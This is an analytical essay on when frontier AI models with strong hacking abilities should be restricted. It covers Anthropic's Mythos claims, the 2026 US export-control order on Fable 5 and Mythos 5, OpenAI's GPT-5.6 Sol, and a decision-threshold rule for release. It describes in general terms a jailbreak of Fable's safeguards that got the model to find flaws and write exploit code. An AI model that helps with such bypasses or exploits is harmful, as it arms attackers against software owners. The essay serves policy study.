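Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* sets out the company's case. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker crash a computer remotely, had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic found it and several other OpenBSD bugs in 1,000 runs that cost about $20,000 in total. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two to four flaws into a working attack on the Linux kernel.

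The most striking result was on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mythos Preview successfully exploited 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Understanding AI points out that this tested only one of Firefox's several layers of defence. The successes also relied mostly on two flaws that Mozilla has since fixed, and without them the model generally made only partial progress. The 72% therefore measures how reliably the model could exploit a couple of useful flaws, which is less impressive than it sounds but still far beyond Opus 4.6.

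Outsiders couldn't check most of the rest, because 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates. Without knowing how often the model produced false positives, which are reported flaws that turn out not to be real, readers can't easily interpret "thousands". A program that flagged every line of code would find every flaw and still be useless. The OpenBSD result also came without a false-positive rate, so the several real bugs found in 1,000 runs could have come with a handful of false alarms or with hundreds.

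False alarms matter more to defenders, who have to read the reports, than to attackers, who can try an exploit and see whether it works. So Khlaaf's objection weakens the case for keeping the model from criminals less than it weakens Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding flaws.

The security expert Bruce Schneier went further and called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post identifies the main dispute as whether Mythos is significantly better than existing models at finding and exploiting flaws. If criminals could already do the same with older models, withholding Mythos would achieve little.

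In its June review, Epoch AI was more confident that the model had improved at writing exploits than at finding flaws. The review includes some evidence for the sceptics. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a huge body of code, so AISLE's claim is only a partial rebuttal to Anthropic. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

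The organisations in Project Glasswing were mostly more impressed. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model hadn't found any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But these partners got early access from Anthropic, and Palo Alto Networks' praise for frontier models in general isn't evidence that Mythos Preview is better than the others.

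Epoch AI also offers a partial answer to Khlaaf. Both Cloudflare and the curl maintainers said there were few false positives. Four of the five reports on curl were wrong, but four false alarms are few for such a large program. Epoch thinks the model's skill at writing exploits helps, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Khlaaf had asked for a false-positive rate across many programs, which nobody in this exchange measured.

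Epoch's review is less independent than it looks because it could use only existing results. Much of the jump in its hacking index came from four sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic built SCONE-Bench from 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Epoch took the model's 100% score on it from a remark in a post. The AI Security Institute's results provide firmer support, although they concern systems with weak security.

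On this evidence Anthropic's caution was reasonable, even if some of its claims were inflated. Someone who can quickly write exploits for known flaws can attack the many organisations that are slow to install updates. That danger exists whether or not the model is also unusually good at finding new flaws.

### A missing answer in Anthropic's survey

Outside reviewers can find mistakes without running the model. METR did this when it reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how its staff used the model.

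Anthropic mistakenly counted a missing response as a negative one. The effect of this depends on what the missing person would have answered. Suppose a company asks ten people whether a model could do their job, nine say no and one doesn't reply. Reporting that none out of ten said yes, instead of none out of nine, only lowers the top of the 95% Wilson interval from 30% to 28%. But if the tenth person would have said yes, the company has counted the most important answer as a no.

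METR's broader and more serious criticism was that the survey had too few participants, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

It agreed with the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating such a field. The absence of public reports is only evidence if people outside the company are using the model. For an unreleased model, reviewers have to rely much more on the developer's own argument, so a miscounted survey would matter more.

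METR published two versions of its review. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other anticipates Anthropic's corrections. METR recommends reading the original version. This is good practice, because a reader who saw only the corrected report would not learn what the company had got wrong.

### What outside testers need from developers

Before a release, outside testers can use only the version that the developer provides, for as long as the developer allows. As a result, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, and Irregular had too little time to try GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction. Irregular's article on Astra doesn't specify which safeguards were active on the version Irregular tested, so readers can't tell how many of the 140 unsolved challenges Astra refused and how many it tried and failed.

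Outside testers also need permission to publish some of their evidence. Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence from the November report on research speed. METR also used non-public material in its review of the February risk report, so readers can't follow every step of its reasoning. Some details are withheld for security rather than commercial reasons. Irregular left out technical details of the flaws Astra found because people may still be running the affected software.

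After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would give outside partners recommended security controls for running higher-risk evaluations. That seems sensible when a test can escape into someone else's computers, but small research groups may not be able to afford the controls, which would leave fewer outsiders able to check the results that matter most.

Anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale and share the results with whomever they like. In June 2026 a customer tested a model and shared the results, and within days Anthropic had to switch off its two best models.

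### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

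Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make the discovery less accidental.

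The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and switched both models off for everyone that evening. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

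The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A source close to the company said it got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. A White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

#### What Amazon found

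Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government at first gave the company only verbal evidence, but Anthropic then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The method in the report was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Fable identified several flaws this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

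Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

Checking whether Haiku 4.5 could write the same code was the right test of whether the material Amazon obtained was dangerous in itself, because if it can, an attacker gains nothing by getting the code from Fable. But the test can't show how much more someone who kept trying would have obtained with the bypass, and Amazon's examples are only a lower bound on what it could unlock. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

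Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, don't also present. O'Brien quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. He called it "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the aim was to beat China. Stamos is also chief product officer at Corridor, an AI security company, so he isn't disinterested. His finding still carries weight because, unlike most people who commented on the order, he had seen an analysis of the evidence.

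#### The administration's case

Officials thought Amazon's findings were "proof" of a national security problem. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that relays Politico's reporting, adds that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified the findings. If so, the verification would answer Anthropic and Stamos only if it confirmed that the bypass gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, not just that the bypass works.

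There may have been other evidence. According to Financial Express, Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same method, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic disputed the suspicion and said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter.

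Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, so it warrants some caution. If it is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether the ability in question was unique to these models and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Kessler's reported testimony doesn't answer those questions. Without the answers, nobody outside the government can tell whether it had strong secret evidence or mainly Amazon's report.

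Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule that, as the members of Congress noted, concerns military-intelligence uses. Neither refers to a capability threshold like those in the companies' policies, so the government could restrict the models without claiming that either model had crossed one.

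#### Did officials apply a Fable result to Mythos?

The only specific test result that officials are known to have relied on concerned Fable 5, but the order covered both models. The administration hasn't publicly explained why.

Officials could have drawn conclusions about Fable from Mythos. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and Fable has the same underlying model, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may be able to use Mythos's abilities. Fable does have those underlying abilities, but it is doubtful whether Amazon's bypass gave access to them, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it didn't.

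Reasoning from Fable to Mythos would be much weaker, because a flaw in Fable's safeguards provides no new information about a model that already has fewer safeguards. Anthropic protected Mythos mainly by restricting who could use it, and Amazon's finding was not relevant to those restrictions.

Officials were separately worried about who was using these models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations for Mythos access, which the administration approved, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

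If so, Amazon's finding may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. That would explain why the order included Mythos even if nobody applied a Fable result to it, and why the government chose an export control, which is designed to decide who gets a technology. But this account is pieced together from news reports with unnamed sources, and neither Lutnick's letter as reported nor Kessler's testimony confirms it.

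#### Why Mythos came back first

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick wrote in a new letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The licence exemption covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

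Releasing the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the government cared most about who had access. A short list of vetted companies is easy to supervise, while Fable had a huge public user base and a known bypass. The order of return is therefore consistent with officials judging each version by its users and safeguards as well as by the ability the two share.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available to users worldwide again the next day. Mythos remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

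The fix addressed one jailbreak method but did not solve the general problem. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and Reddie agrees that perfection is unattainable at present. If any bypass were grounds for a ban, every leading model would have to be withdrawn from sale.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how little effort they take to use, and how easily others could discover them. Amazon's method would probably score low on the first if Anthropic's tests with weaker models are right. It could score quite high on the last two, because asking a model to fix the flaws in some code is an ordinary request. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and the first item on its scale matches its own defence. That item is still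 the right one to start with, because scoring it requires the comparison with other models that the government never published.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the request to OpenAI

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick two days before the announcement.

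O'Brien reports that Sol "does not cross the company's own risk threshold". That can only mean the Critical threshold, because OpenAI was treating Sol as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI said it was cautious because of the general jump in ability and the chance of unforeseen risks when people combine the model with other tools. It also said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default.

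The administration hasn't published any test result as the basis for its request. Officials may have relied on what OpenAI showed them, on their own tests, or on their general alarm after Mythos. Nothing in the public record shows that they applied a score from an Anthropic model to Sol.

Such a comparison would have been possible, because CyScenarioBench results exist for both companies' models and Irregular told Epoch AI that its numbers are comparable between developers. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, and Sol scored 27% in Irregular's later report. On this one test, Sol did about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April. This gives some support to a cautious launch, but the test has only about ten scenarios, and Sol's score may come from a different version or set-up than the one officials saw in June.

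OpenAI's participation was formally voluntary. Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. But Sol's limited launch came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who gets the newest models, without any law, process or oversight.

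The limited preview, open to only about 20 customers, lasted 13 days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published for the wider launch on July 9, still treats Sol as High in cybersecurity and biology.

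## When uncertain evidence justifies restricting access

When the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, it published no estimate of how likely the model was to be dangerous or of what would be lost by limiting access. Anyone who restricts a model on uncertain evidence needs at least a rough estimate of both.

Doctors face a similar decision when they have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a rule for that situation, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain and extend. Applied to AI models, it needs three quantities:

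- p, the chance that the untested model is over the capability threshold
- L, the loss from leaving the model unrestricted if it is over
- C, the cost of restricting the model if it isn't

Leaving the model unrestricted has an expected loss of p × L. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Restriction is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

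The right-hand side is the cut-off, which can be almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but would want to be almost certain of a cancer diagnosis before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. By the same reasoning, extra monitoring of a model's users requires less certainty than cancelling a release.

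L is the damage that the restriction would prevent, minus what legitimate users lose when they can't use a very capable model. It excludes damage that attackers would do anyway with other tools. L is an average, so if an over-threshold model had a 1% chance of leading to a $10 billion attack that the restriction would prevent, L would be $100 million before subtracting legitimate users' losses.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule fails when the outcome is part of the definition of the disease, because the doctor then counts the outcome twice. The same double counting would happen here if p were the chance of a catastrophe and we multiplied it by an L that already includes that chance, so p covers only what the model can do.

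### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is over a hacking threshold. A close variant of the model then gets a high score on a hacking benchmark. The developer estimates that a variant would score this high 60% of the time if the new model were over the threshold and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the result is three times as likely if the new model is over the threshold.

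This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a chance of about 43%.

The same score from a less similar variant would be weaker evidence about the new model. With probabilities of 45% and 30%, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, which would raise the odds to 0.375 and the chance to about 27%.

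| Evidence | Chance of a crossing | Decision if L = 2C (cut-off 33%) | Decision if L = 50C (cut-off 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate only | 20% | Leave unrestricted | Restrict |
| High score from a close variant | 43% | Restrict | Restrict |
| Same score from a less similar variant | 27% | Leave unrestricted | Restrict |

When L is twice C, the decision depends on how similar the tested variant is, so everything that affects the likelihood ratio is worth arguing about. When L is 50 times C, the benchmark result doesn't change the decision, because the starting estimate alone already justifies restricting the model. Only a result more than 12.5 times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it would reverse that decision.

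A developer in the second situation should say that it is restricting the model because the possible harm is so large and it already thought a crossing fairly likely. If it cites the benchmark score instead, critics will focus on the benchmark rather than on the 20% and the 50, which are the figures they should question. They could show that the score was worthless without weakening the case for the restriction.

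Estimates of L and C will usually be rough. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that reliable methods for estimating risks are lacking. But the rule also shows what a decision to restrict assumes about L and C. A developer that restricts a model at p = 27% is acting as though L is at least 2.7 times C, because the break-even ratio is (1 − p) ÷ p. Outsiders may find it easier to judge whether that ratio is plausible than to estimate L from scratch.

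### Testing before deciding

Pauker and Kassirer's rule assumes that no further test is available, but an untested AI model can nearly always be given the full test it hasn't had. Pauker extended the rule in 1980 to cover cases where a further test is available. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the extended rule as having two cut-offs. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

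Suppose L is twice C, and the developer could briefly hold the model back to run a conclusive test. Let t, the total cost of the test and the delay, be a tenth of C. Testing is better than immediate release when p is above t ÷ L, which is 5%, and better than a long restriction without a test when p is below 1 − t ÷ C, which is 90%. All three estimates in the table are within that range, so the developer should hold the model back and test it in every case, including the two where the simpler rule would have left it unrestricted. Real tests are less conclusive, which narrows the range, but when t is small, a test would have to be very inaccurate for the range to disappear.

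A short hold is worth most when release can't be undone. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it if a later test goes badly, so releasing it a few weeks early risks only the harm done in those weeks. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights therefore puts all of L at risk on the day of release, while a two-week delay has the same drawbacks as it would for any other model.

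### Can anyone refute "cannot rule out"?

Critics of precautionary restrictions object that a "cannot rule out" finding, such as OpenAI's on Astra, is impossible to disprove, because a model that fails a test might have passed with a better harness or more time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If that uncertainty is enough to justify a restriction, a developer or government could restrict any model indefinitely.

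But claims that a model is safe have the same weakness. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) looks at safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These arguments often assume that if a model doesn't show a capability in tests, it probably can't use it to cause harm, and that testers will see signs of a dangerous capability before it develops. Neither assumption is certain, and a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview makes the second harder to rely on.

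The objection is right about the phrase, but it is much weaker against a restriction that comes with a probability, because tests can lower a probability without bringing it to zero. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance that the new model has crossed the threshold at 43%. Experts then spend several weeks using the model to attack hardened software and make no progress. If that failure is six times as likely with a model below the threshold as with one above it, the chance falls to about 11%. This is below the 33% cut-off that applies when L is twice C, so the developer should lift the restriction.

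When L is 50 times C, 11% is still far too high. A second failure, equally informative and fully independent of the first, would lower the chance to 2.04%, still just above the cut-off of 1.96%. Tests of the same model are rarely independent, so in practice the developer would need even more tests. At these stakes, better safeguards are a more realistic way to meet the cut-off than more testing. If safeguards prevented 95% of the harm, L would fall from 50C to 2.5C, the cut-off would rise to 29%, and a model at 11% could go on sale.

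Part of the dispute about the burden of proof comes from confusing who has to produce the evidence with how strong it has to be. Developers are the natural choice to produce the evidence, because they have the model and the skills to test it, and because makers of bridges and toys already have to show that their products are safe. How strong the evidence has to be depends on the cut-off for the particular restriction. A developer can therefore be required to run the tests without also having to prove that its model is harmless.

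A government that overrides a developer also has some burden of proof. If it keeps its evidence secret, as happened with the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the developer can't run the test that might prove the government wrong.

### What defenders lose

Restricting a model that can hack also keeps it from people who would use it to find and fix flaws. Project Glasswing made it possible to estimate this effect because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only some companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large US organisations that had the model with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The 13 organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them.

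The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because Anthropic chose the participants and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of the study that puts the increase at only about 40% when the comparison group is 26 large firms outside China. That is still a substantial gain, but the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group.

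Mosk also found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the 13 organisations' flaws after the launch. The share exploited within a month of disclosure had been 1.4%, and it fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. So the result is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but much weaker evidence that the organisations suffered fewer attacks.

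Restricting access disadvantaged those left out. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws in other companies' software, didn't get Mythos Preview and had to compete with in-house teams that did. Those who had previously worked only on the 13 organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They stayed in business and gave some extra attention to software the model hadn't been used on, but the firms without access had no equivalent tool.

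Vetted access therefore reduces C without removing it. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, leave defenders behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports a similar complaint from Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j. He said Hugging Face had to use open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it couldn't access frontier models that were capable enough. Rathle doesn't work for Hugging Face, but if he's right, a restriction meant to protect organisations from AI-assisted hacking made it harder for Hugging Face to defend itself.

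These losses also occur when the model is over the threshold, and may be greatest then, because a model that is better at hacking is also more useful for finding flaws. A developer that counts them only in C, the loss from restricting a harmless model, will set the cut-off too low.

### Attackers with open-weight models

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions mostly stop defenders rather than attackers. Attackers can download an open-weight model only a few months behind the best closed ones, strip out its refusals and train it further for hacking. They also have good reason to avoid hosted models, because the developer can monitor them and cut off their access. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Saxe concludes that developers should make strong hacking abilities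 widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

In terms of the rule, Saxe is arguing that L is small. If attackers could do 90% of the damage with a free model, L would fall from 50C to 5C and the cut-off would rise from 2% to 17%. The developer in the example would still restrict its model at 20%, which is just above the cut-off. If attackers could do 98% of the damage with the free model, L would equal C, the cut-off would be 50%, and none of the evidence in the table would be enough to justify restricting the model.

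How much damage they could do depends on the size of the gap. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. US government testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. They also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help with exploit development.

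Newer results show a larger gap on harder tasks. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that in tests by the evaluation company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the more difficult scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. DeepSeek's attempts cost $2 to $3 each and OpenAI's cost $17 to $46, so an attacker who can retry safely might prefer the weaker model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

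That 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that Mosk quotes from CAISI for the older Mythos Preview, although the two tests may have used different set-ups. The similarity suggests that by the end of August anyone could download a model with an ability that Anthropic had withheld in April.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats this as a test of the original warnings. Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, that little had visibly changed since, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October, followed. Lambert largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and he accepts that "fine" understates the turbulence for anyone who wasn't expecting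 it. It's too early to say who was right. The wave came within about two months of GLM-5.3's release, but defenders with restricted models were also searching much harder for flaws than before, and disclosing a flaw doesn't mean that anyone has used it in an attack.

The evidence that criminals use open models is firmer. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Saxe's claim that attackers avoid closed models is weaker, since a Chinese state-sponsored group built its attack tools around Claude Code in 2025.

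Ding and Anderson also describe a change that could weaken the argument from substitutes. In November 2026 Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced offensive abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If other developers hold back too, each restriction prevents more harm. For now, the main benefit of a restriction is the delay of a few months, which is useful only if defenders use it to fix their software.

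### Publicity and commercial advantage

Since 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the largest version of its language model GPT-2, people have accused developers of withholding models for publicity. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some researchers thought OpenAI's decision a wise precaution and others dismissed it as a PR stunt. Restricting a model can bring a developer money as well as attention. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but planned to charge the large companies that were its Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out.

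A restriction that brings a company good publicity may still be correct, because the company's motives don't change what its model can do. But those motives matter when the company supplies its own figures for p, L and C. A company that sells access to a restricted model bears only part of the burden of restricting it, and independent researchers and smaller firms bear much of the rest, so the company may underestimate C. Companies can also be biased against restriction, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that they may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

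One way to check whether a company's concern is real is to see whether it also restricts its own use of the model. OpenAI's internal limits on Astra slowed its own research and gave it nothing to sell, so they are better evidence of concern than selling access only to vetted customers.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is an early case of a developer using results from smaller versions of a model to decide whether to release a larger one. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, followed over nine months by versions with 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models got bigger.

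OpenAI was mainly worried about convincing fake text. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' output out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The number of parameters roughly doubled each time, so extrapolating from the first increase would have predicted about 7.3 for the largest version. Its measured score was lower and more reassuring.

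OpenAI also monitored how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2. It found no strong evidence of misuse, even though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. This was only moderately reassuring about the largest version, because criminals who ignore a weak tool may take up a stronger one. Developers now more often release a model to trusted users first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. They can then observe the same model that everyone else will get, though these first users are less likely to misuse it.

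By November 2019, OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 was probably preventing very little. Other developers had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could build their own. The company still kept to its schedule, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, thought at the time that staging wasn't particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Setting a precedent was a reasonable aim when the restriction did so little harm, but it would be a poor reason to keep a valuable security tool from defenders for nine months.

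### Conditions for lifting a restriction

A developer should start with the mildest restriction that deals with the danger, because a lower C justifies acting on weaker evidence. Bowen and colleagues propose testing models both with and without safeguards, which helps with this choice. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, they think the developer may be able to offer it as a hosted service with appropriate restrictions, but shouldn't release the weights. If its refusals are weak, the developer needs stronger safeguards before any deployment.

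The developer should also name in advance the result that would end the restriction. A condition such as "until we are confident" is too vague to check. A better condition would be that an outside team, with a stated budget and the final version of the model, fails to break into a given set of hardened targets. Where the stakes are too high for any test of the model's capabilities to justify ending the restriction, the condition should concern safeguards, such as the share of known jailbreak methods they block. Either way, direct testing should begin as soon as the model exists, since evidence from related models loses most of its value once the model has its own results.

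An expiry date protects against a restriction that continues only because nobody reviews it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen the safeguards. It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and warned affected organisations before it released the weights later that month.

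Two weeks is very little time to repair 269 projects. Publishing weights is also the one step for which a fixed date is dangerous, because the date arrives whether or not the tests have gone well. It is reasonable to make a hosted model available automatically when a restriction expires, since the developer can restrict it again. For open weights, the date should only trigger a new decision. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard length for the stages of a release. It also reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service, so a planned delay works only if the weights stay secure.

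A developer that judges whether the conditions are met has a conflict of interest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board". The board would let outside auditors publish unflattering findings without fear of losing early access next time. It could also lift a restriction that the company profits from keeping.
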